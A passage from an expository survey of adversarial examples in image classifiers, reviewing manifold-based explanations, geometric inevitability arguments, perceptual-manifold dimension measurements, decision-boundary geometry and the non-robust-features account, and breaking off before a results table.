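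This experiment shows that the errors lie off the manifold, but not that missing data caused them. The noise experiment in the last row of the table comes closer to showing that. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel of the training images, which spread the training distribution in all the off-manifold directions. This removed about 92% of the errors under attack, and most of those that remained were close calls, like ordinary mistakes. Once the training data covered the area around the manifold, the network behaved there much as it did on the manifold.

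Noise could also help for a different reason, by masking faint patterns that a network might otherwise rely on. Kindermans and Staats accept that their results don't rule out this explanation. After noise training, a perturbation found by search was still much more harmful than random noise of the same length, and most of its effect still came from its off-manifold part.

The protection weakened at higher resolution. With 120 by 120 pixels, the best attack along the manifold lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. An attack on the pixels with an L2 norm of 0.30, which is the same change per pixel as before, reduced the noise-trained network to 88.52%. The training noise has a large total norm but a standard deviation of only 0.08 in any one direction, so a perturbation of 0.15 is about two standard deviations and one of 0.30 is almost four. This may be why the noise protects less well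 against the larger perturbation. Kindermans and Staats also note that noise training worked much less well in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they do not expect it to scale indefinitely.

### Errors on the data surface

Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two spheres centered on the origin of a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, but there were still adversarial examples on the spheres.

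Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. They found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They explain this by the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, on which nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from typical points if they all sit in one cap around a pole, but even a cap with a tiny share of the surface extends almost to the equator, where most points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

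Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million at most 0.23. To push the nearest errors out to 0.30, a network would need an error rate of about one in 100 billion. The formula does not depend on the network, and the three architectures that Gilmer and colleagues trained all came close to the limit.

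The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold. Whether the same is true of images is less certain. The spheres are 499-dimensional surfaces with a single off-manifold direction, whereas Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one class occupy about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072. When Gilmer and colleagues lowered the dimension of the space below 100, their search no longer found any errors, although some may have existed.

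They also tested whether the same geometry could explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies an average of 6.59 away from the digits. A real convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of the digits, but its nearest errors were an average of 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits allows errors to be about five times as far away, so something other than the geometry must bring them so close.

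Missing data may play a part even on the spheres. In 500 dimensions, 25 million training points per sphere are very sparse, and a new point is typically about 1.2 from the nearest one. The errors lie inside the support of the training distribution but far from every training example. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with units that square their inputs, for which they could calculate exactly whether any errors exist. After a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of its 500 axes. After 50 million, it had no errors anywhere on either sphere.

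### Are some adversarial examples unavoidable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended this kind of argument to images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a high-dimensional cube. Consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density that images of this class reach anywhere, with U = 1 if they spread evenly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or can change class under a perturbation of L2 norm ε, with probability at least

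1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is 99.97%. For small colour photographs, a step of length 1 is short compared with the cube. The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, if a set fills half the cube, almost every point in the other half is close to it. The result covers every change in the predicted class, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, for which some of the perturbations would also change the true class.

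The guarantee depends on U being small, but for real images U is enormous. If a class used only half of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, U would be at least 2^3072, a number with 925 digits, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 18. If the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite and there is no guarantee at all.

Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the manifold and makes U finite again. However, U is still far too large to be useful. For a single image with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the guarantee applies only to perturbations of length 37 or more, which is longer than the pixel vector of a uniformly mid-grey image. A 20-dimensional family of images would lower this threshold only slightly. The theorem therefore does not show that small adversarial perturbations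 of photographs are unavoidable.

An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues also suggests that geometry alone does not explain adversarial examples. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that if each pixel becomes a 2 by 2 block, the perturbation that is certain to fool every possible classifier becomes exactly twice as long, and so does the image. Enlarging the digits therefore makes the task no harder in principle. Yet classifiers with ordinary training became much more vulnerable, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in training.

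The off-manifold account predicts this outcome, because the enlargement adds 2,352 dimensions in which the digits do not vary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks, where a larger gap between the dimension of the input and that of the data makes off-manifold attacks easier without changing accuracy on ordinary data.

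The number of pixels does not fully determine how easily a classifier is fooled. CIFAR-10 photographs and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which spread over more of the space of possible images.

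### Moving the camera and the lights

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for errors among rendered images of three-dimensional objects. They trained networks on about half a million images from 11 categories, drawing the camera's position, direction and field of view, and the lighting, from known uniform distributions. They then took an image that a network classified correctly and varied either the camera or the lights, within the ranges used in training, until the network made an error. They used an evolutionary search method, which does not need gradients.

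For ResNet18, a search over camera changes found an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. A search over lighting changes found an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. None of these images contains artificial noise, and each could have appeared in the training set.

| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Fooled by a camera change | Fooled by a lighting change |
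|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

Madan and colleagues take these results as evidence that adversarial examples arise because most data lie close to a true class boundary, which a model can only learn approximately. A simpler reading is that the networks were not very good at the task. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of the images without any search, so it is not surprising that a small camera change often leads to another error. With almost no exceptions, the less accurate a network was, the more often a camera change caused an error.

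This reading doesn't cover their experiment with two classes of random points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but until the training set was very large, the search found errors inside the correct box from nearly every starting point. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed to prevent this almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million were not enough.

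Each class fills its box, so there are no off-manifold directions. The errors were near the edge of the box that faces the other class, where there were probably no training points. The average of 100 random coordinates between −10 and 10 is almost always between −3 and 3, but an attacker can push all the coordinates towards 10 at once and still stay in the box. The density is the same in that corner as in the rest of the box, but the corner's volume is so small that no realistic sample includes a point from it. As on the spheres, the errors are inside the support but far from the training examples.

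### A proposed division

Stutz and colleagues propose that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that test error measures, and that vulnerability to off-manifold perturbations is largely independent of how well a model generalises.

To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network in two ways. One attack changed the pixels, and the other changed the latent variables, so that it stayed on the manifold. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but hardly changed the success rate of the pixel attack. With fully connected networks, the pixel attack's success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Among adversarially trained networks, however, pixel attacks succeeded less often on those that generalised better.

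Training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary FONTS images, especially when there were few training images. This makes sense if such examples are difficult members of the training distribution. The SineNet results fit the same pattern at a much larger scale. Training on 66 million images made on-manifold errors rare but left the network highly vulnerable to pixel attacks.

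The claim about on-manifold errors follows almost directly from the definition of true error, which counts every mistake on inputs the distribution can produce. But a test set may not reveal these errors. The network trained on the spheres had errors close to typical points, yet it misclassified none of 20 million test points.

The claim that off-manifold errors are independent of generalisation holds only if the training data don't vary in the off-manifold directions. When Kindermans and Staats added noise to the training data in those directions, the errors under attack came to resemble ordinary test errors. The two kinds of error seem to differ in whether there are training examples nearby, and the manifold matters because it determines where those examples are.

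Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, reach a similar division from theory. They prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it is invariant to the same transformations as the data distribution and has low confidence far from the training data. The spheres network failed the first condition because nothing in its design made it ignore rotations. A rotation-invariant model would need only one training point from each sphere. Gal and Smith also tested models on synthetic data derived from MNIST, for which they could calculate the true density, and found that the adversarial images lay off the manifold.

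### Photographs and learned manifolds

For photographs, researchers have to replace the true manifold with a generative model, a network that learns to produce images resembling its training data. Stutz and colleagues trained one such model for each class, with 10 latent variables, and searched for adversarial examples among the models' outputs. The separate models were meant to keep the true label fixed. Kindermans and Staats object that classes can overlap, since some handwritten 1s and 7s look identical.

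Generative models also make mistakes. On FONTS, some supposedly on-manifold examples were misshapen letters that the original program could never have drawn. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most of the examples were not very realistic. An error on such an image may be an off-manifold error, because the generator has produced an image off the true manifold. This may be why the link between on-manifold errors and test error was less clear on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, than on FONTS.

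The strongest published case for on-manifold attacks has the same difficulty. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked networks through the latent variables of generative models and compared the results with those of ordinary pixel attacks.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
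|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold (latent) attacks are more powerful than pixel attacks. With ordinary training, this is true only for CIFAR-10, where the difference is small. Adversarial training on pixel attacks protected networks much better against pixel attacks than against latent ones on all three datasets, but the comparison is uneven because the latent attack has no limit on how much the pixels may change. Training on latent attacks also gave little protection against pixel attacks, under which the networks scored at most 3.21%.

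Xiao and colleagues also compared size-limited perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, restricting them either to the 500 directions in which the images vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% in the high-variance directions and to 22% in the low-variance ones, compared with 5.27% for an unrestricted attack. If vulnerability came only from directions in which the images barely vary, the low-variance attack should have been stronger. However, a perturbation within the 500 high-variance directions can still leave a curved image manifold of about 20 dimensions. The flat space those directions span contains the main variation in the photographs, but also many combinations that do not look like photographs.

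Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much more convincing photographs than the earlier generators. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used one to make adversarial images for ImageNet classifiers. Images made with VGGNet as the source also fooled a ResNet 70.6% of the time and a ShuffleNet 97.8% of the time. These images may be closer to the true manifold than the output of older generators, but a high success rate doesn't prove that they lie on it.

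The true label of an adversarial example can also become doubtful. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. When the steering was too strong, the images sometimes contained an object of the wrong class, so the classifier was not clearly mistaken. Some other errors were confusions between similar dog breeds.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) tests robustness to on-manifold and off-manifold noise separately. It estimates the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and adds noise either along that space or at right angles to it. Adversarially trained models were relatively more robust to the off-manifold noise, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that adversarial training does little against on-manifold attacks. Some newer papers do not measure the two directions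 separately. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that ordinary perturbations point mostly off the manifold, and designs attacks that suppress the off-manifold part.

In principle, diffusion models could supply what a direct measurement on photographs needs. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that a well-trained one approximates the closest point on the manifold to a given image x by

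x + σ² · s(x, σ),

where σ is a small noise level and s is the score, the direction in which the density of the slightly noisy data rises fastest. The derivative of this formula approximates projection onto the tangent space. With both, a researcher could split an adversarial perturbation into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts and compare the split with that of a random step. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold and that σ tends to zero.

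The density that such a model assigns to an image is a less reliable guide. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) cites evidence that images with the highest density are often too smooth, while richly textured ones have lower density. An image could therefore have low density because it is adversarial, or only because it contains a rich texture such as grass or fur.

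## How much of input space a classifier assigns to each class with confidence

A classifier's softmax probabilities add up to 1 for every possible input, even static, so its classes divide up all of input space, including the regions without training examples. How they divide it matters for adversarial examples, because an attack on a photograph of a dog succeeds when another class's region comes close to the photograph.

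### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed early on that the regions a classifier confidently assigns to a class contain far more than pictures of that class. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes images and keeps the one that the classifier has assigned to each class with the highest confidence so far. One version changed individual pixels, starting from random noise. The other changed small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns.

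Both versions fooled a network trained on MNIST digits. After 200 generations the median confidence was 99.99%, and the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool with pixel noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%. With regular patterns the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on natural images.

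The patterns often contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated such an element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues explain the high confidence by noting that a classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x), and not how likely the image itself is, p(x). It therefore only has to draw boundaries between the classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even if it barely resembles the examples.

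Different networks assign the same labels in parts of these regions. When Nguyen and colleagues gave patterned images to a second ImageNet network that differed from the first only in its random initialisation, the two networks' labels matched 64% of the time. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, they matched about 20% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. This worked fairly well for ImageNet, where the median confidence in fooling images from a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did not help for MNIST. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

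A search can also start from a photograph and move away from it without losing the label. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to raise the network's confidence in the correct class. With changes of up to 40 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the images looked very different from the originals. With changes of up to 80, the network still gave between 65% and 91% of them the original label, depending on the search method. Three other networks gave that label to fewer than 5% of these images. The region for a class therefore extends far from its photographs, but in directions largely specific to one network.

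### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure these regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c above a confidence threshold p₀:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}.

Here D is the number of pixel values, and p₀ is usually 0.9. To draw a sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and raise log p(c | x) by projected gradient steps until the confidence passes p₀. Hein and colleagues searched for confident noise in much the same way, but here the class is chosen in advance and the only constraint is that pixel values stay in the valid range.

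They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

When k directions have equal variance and the others have none, this comes to k.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of the surface the samples lie on, using the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first for a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples. With 20 dimensions, for example, it is at least 10% farther for about 15% of them, while with 500 dimensions this practically never happens. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so for high dimensions the method gives only a lower bound on d.

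| Model | Pixel values | Participation ratio: model, natural images | Two-nearest-neighbour: model, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060, 10 | at least 500, 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650, 10 | at least 412, 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000, 20 | at least 3,450, 45 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000, 20 | not measured |

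CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a threshold of 0.6 on the similarity between image and text embeddings. Natural images reach only about 0.3 for a short description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. The threshold excludes noise, but it must also exclude most real photographs of cats, so the measured set is not really CLIP's concept of a cat.

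The control text was a string of random letters. Its perceptual manifold had a dimension indistinguishable from that for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise, so the high dimension does not depend on the meaning of the text.

Salvatore and colleagues describe the gap between networks and natural images as "exponential misalignment", since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the perceptual manifold for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Networks with lower-dimensional manifolds should then be more robust.

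They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them built to withstand attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the value of 10 for natural images.

In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the class manifolds had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and the samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some of their samples looked like the animals.

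### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simplified model. They treat the perceptual manifold as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the cube of possible images, and ask how far a random image lies from it.

Each coordinate of the difference between two random points in the cube has a variance of 1/6, so the squared distance between them averages D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. The formula for the average squared distance is

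(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For their calculations they drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which roughly matches the volume they estimate for a standard network's manifold.

They report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. With these radii R is 19.3, and √512 is 22.6, so the formula gives only about 11 at full dimension. It is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which underestimates the effect of the short axes. Solving for the closest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, which agrees with their simulation.

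A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 moves an image by at most 1.74, so in this model a typical image would be safe from it even at full dimension. Real standard networks are much more vulnerable.

The radii also affect the distance more than the last few dimensions do. Going from 3,060 to 3,072 dimensions reduces the squared distance by only 2. A ball of radius 6 with all 3,072 dimensions would lie at a squared distance of about 276 from a random image, over five times that of the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine the distance.

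### What the measured dimension means

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold that contains an image has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if its confidence at one image is above 90%, it stays above 90% for small enough changes in every direction. The same is true of robust networks and of people, who still see a cat when very faint static is added to a photograph of one. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network would accept as a cat with a collection of actual cat photographs, which is much smaller than the set of everything a person would accept.

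Their estimates measure how the samples spread out, which depends on where the samples start. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the million samples from the standard CIFAR-10 network had one of about 3,060. The search had moved these samples very little, because the squared distance from the starting noise to the perceptual manifold falls towards zero for the networks with the highest dimensions. The samples' frequency spectrum was also as flat as that of white noise. Their high dimension may therefore be little more than the dimension of the noise they started from.

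Something similar could partly explain why Salvatore and colleagues found that the search had to travel farther to reach perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The dimension and the distance are both measured from the same search, and samples can lose the variety of the noise only by moving a long way towards the same class.

The 90% confidence threshold also makes the comparison between networks uneven. Standard networks often give their correct predictions at least 95% confidence, so most ordinary test images lie inside their perceptual manifolds. Robust networks typically give 60% to 70%, so most test images lie outside theirs. For a robust network, the search has to find images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, so it isn't surprising that these are farther away and more alike.

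The observation that noise needs only a tiny change to enter any chosen class still holds. Salvatore and colleagues found the same for natural images, for which the distances were slightly shorter than for noise and closely correlated with them. This finding is about closeness, and it nearly restates adversarial vulnerability, since robust accuracy measures how often the boundary is more than a fixed distance from the input.

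A linear example shows that a class's region can have high dimension whether it is near typical images or far from them. Let w be a vector of length 1 whose 3,072 weights have equal size and random signs, and suppose a network assigns an image x to "cat" whenever w·x exceeds its average over random images by at least t. Noise pushed just far enough to meet this condition still varies in 3,071 directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,060 whatever t is. When t is 1.44, the usual attack can reach the region from a typical image. When t is 5.8, the region is more than three times as far away as the attack can reach.

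In this example, with t at 1.44, the region takes up only about three ten-millionths of the cube, yet it is close to nearly every image. Ten classes sharing the cube can have no more than a tenth of it each on average, but a class does not need a large share to be close to almost every point.

### Slicing input space from real images

In an older experiment that didn't start from noise, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated the dimension of the same kind of region by cutting through it with random flat slices. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane generally meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines generally miss each other. Similarly, a random flat slice with d dimensions should meet a region in 3,072-dimensional space if the region has at least 3,072 − d dimensions.

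They placed each slice through a training image of a different class and searched within it for an image of the target class. The smallest slice dimension d at which the search reliably reached 50% confidence gave the estimate. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate for every class was above 3,000 of the 3,072 input dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to turn an image of one class into a confident example of another. Estimates for the data themselves are all far below 3,000, though some differ widely. Three measures gave 98, 260 and 4.5 for single classes of CIFAR-10 images. The 260 is a participation ratio, for which Salvatore and colleagues report about 10.

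This result cannot come from noise in the starting images. But the theory behind the method depends on a region's width relative to its distance from the starting image, so a nearby region counts as high-dimensional, which again makes closeness and dimension hard to separate.

In this experiment, however, higher-dimensional regions mostly went with better performance. Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in networks that were wider or had more training data, and lower dimensions in networks trained on shuffled labels, which cannot generalise. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and other image corruption. The exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

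The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues compared networks with ordinary training and did not measure robustness to attacks. But the contrast casts doubt on whether low dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training changes a network's confidence, its gradients and the distance to its boundaries all at once, and the dimension may change along with them. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A much better test would be to lower it directly, without adversarial training, and then measure robust accuracy.

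### How close the boundaries are

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close images lie to decision boundaries in networks with ordinary training and in networks with adversarial training. They started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, up to 50 directions.

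The table gives the accuracy of two of these networks after a perturbation of a given L2 norm along either the first or the tenth direction found.

| L2 norm | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
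| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

In the network with ordinary training, a step of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions changed every prediction. The perturbations were hard to see even along the 50th direction.

In each subspace, Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions found so far. The typical distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. In a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them.

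Paiton and colleagues found errors that lie behind a continuous boundary, which stays close to the image throughout a subspace of many dimensions. This contradicts the picture of adversarial examples as rare, isolated pockets, which Szegedy and colleagues had likened to the rational numbers. If errors were scattered like that, almost any tiny step away from one would lead back to a correct answer.

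The result also suggests that the linear explanation is incomplete. If a ten-class network were exactly linear, a perfect search of this kind would find at most nine directions, one for each of the other classes, because any further direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. The actual search was approximate, but it found 50 directions for every image, so the boundaries must bend unless the search was very inexact.

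Paiton and colleagues measured the bending directly. The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat surface has zero curvature. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so they used networks with a smooth activation. Boundaries between a test image and its adversarial examples curved more than boundaries between two test images. Curvature was also greater within the subspaces the search found than within random ones.

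Adversarial training moved the boundaries away from the images and flattened them, especially near the images. It affected both distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy on ordinary test images did. The first direction was still the weakest. For perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, the adversarially trained network in the table kept 73.57% accuracy along the tenth direction but only 36.33% along the first.

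Fifty directions are a small part of 3,072, and these measurements don't show how the boundary behaves in the rest. Paiton and colleagues also left out sampled directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values. In some subspaces this removed up to 60% of the directions for ordinary training and up to 40% for adversarial training. The boundary tends to be distant in these directions, so the averages probably make it look closer than it is. On MNIST, where many pixels are already fully black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

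The measurements also do not separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions. A boundary could be close to an image because the training data did not determine the slope there, or because the network learned to respond to a faint pattern that predicts the label. The measured distance would be the same in both cases.

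## The rival explanation from predictive but fragile patterns

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, sometimes into the same wrong class. Untrained directions cannot easily explain this, because the random weights left in them differ from network to network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, compares errors outside the training data to bugs in the parts of a hastily written program that its tests do not cover. It would be odd for independently written programs to share such bugs.

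Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but far from always. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used projected gradient descent to make a network assign CIFAR-10 images to a chosen wrong class, with perturbations of L∞ norm at most 8/255. In 52.1% of cases, a newly trained network of the same architecture also assigned the image to that class. But Serban and colleagues describe a large study in which examples aimed at a chosen class did not transfer between architectures. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports attacks that failed to transfer even between transformers that differed only in random seed.

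### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share errors because they learn the same patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

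E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is non-robust if the worst permitted perturbation reverses this relation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0.

Their theory covers two classes with normally distributed inputs, and a simple case shows that fragility does not require missing data. Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so it predicts the class from the sign of x₁ + 40x₂. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first coordinate alone. But for a typical input of the first class, (1, 0.1), this sum is only 5, so lowering the second coordinate by slightly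 more than 0.125 changes the prediction. More training data would not help, because this is already the most accurate classifier for the distribution.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set.

1. They took a training image, say of a cat, and picked a target class, say "dog".
2. They searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network label the image "dog".
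3. They stored the altered image with the label "dog", although a person would still see a cat.

They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network from scratch on the result, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. In one version they picked the target class at random, and in the other the original class determined it, so that every cat, for example, was labeled "dog". Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

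| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is lower but is stronger evidence. In that training set the visible object predicts the label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would get every clean test image wrong. The 43.7% must come from something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of the target class.

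An untrained direction would not produce this result. In the earlier function x₁ + c·x₂, every real input has x₂ = 0. If c is large, an attacker can alter the output by changing x₂, and a new network trained on the altered inputs could learn that x₂ predicts the label. But clean test inputs all have x₂ = 0, so this would not help the network classify them.

The experiment is needed because the formal definition doesn't separate the two cases. Nakkiran objects that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, and x₁ + c·x₂ is such a counterpart of x₁. Ilyas and colleagues concede a similar gap in their definition and point out that a network trained on perturbations of that kind would not do well on clean images.

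They also tested the link with transfer by training five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

Later work disagrees about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes them as looking like noise to people, and reports that they also occur in medical images.

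One objection is that the perturbations may contain faint visible cues of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. Such cues are a less likely explanation in the fixed-target version, where they would have to outweigh the complete picture of another animal.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

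Nakkiran showed that there are also adversarial examples without useful features. He trained ten extra networks that differed from the attacked network f only in their random initialisation. He then searched for a perturbation that lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y),

where L is the loss, t the target class, y the true class and f_i the extra networks. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the others right. The table compares this with an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, both at 8/255. For the last column, Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target training experiment with each kind of example.

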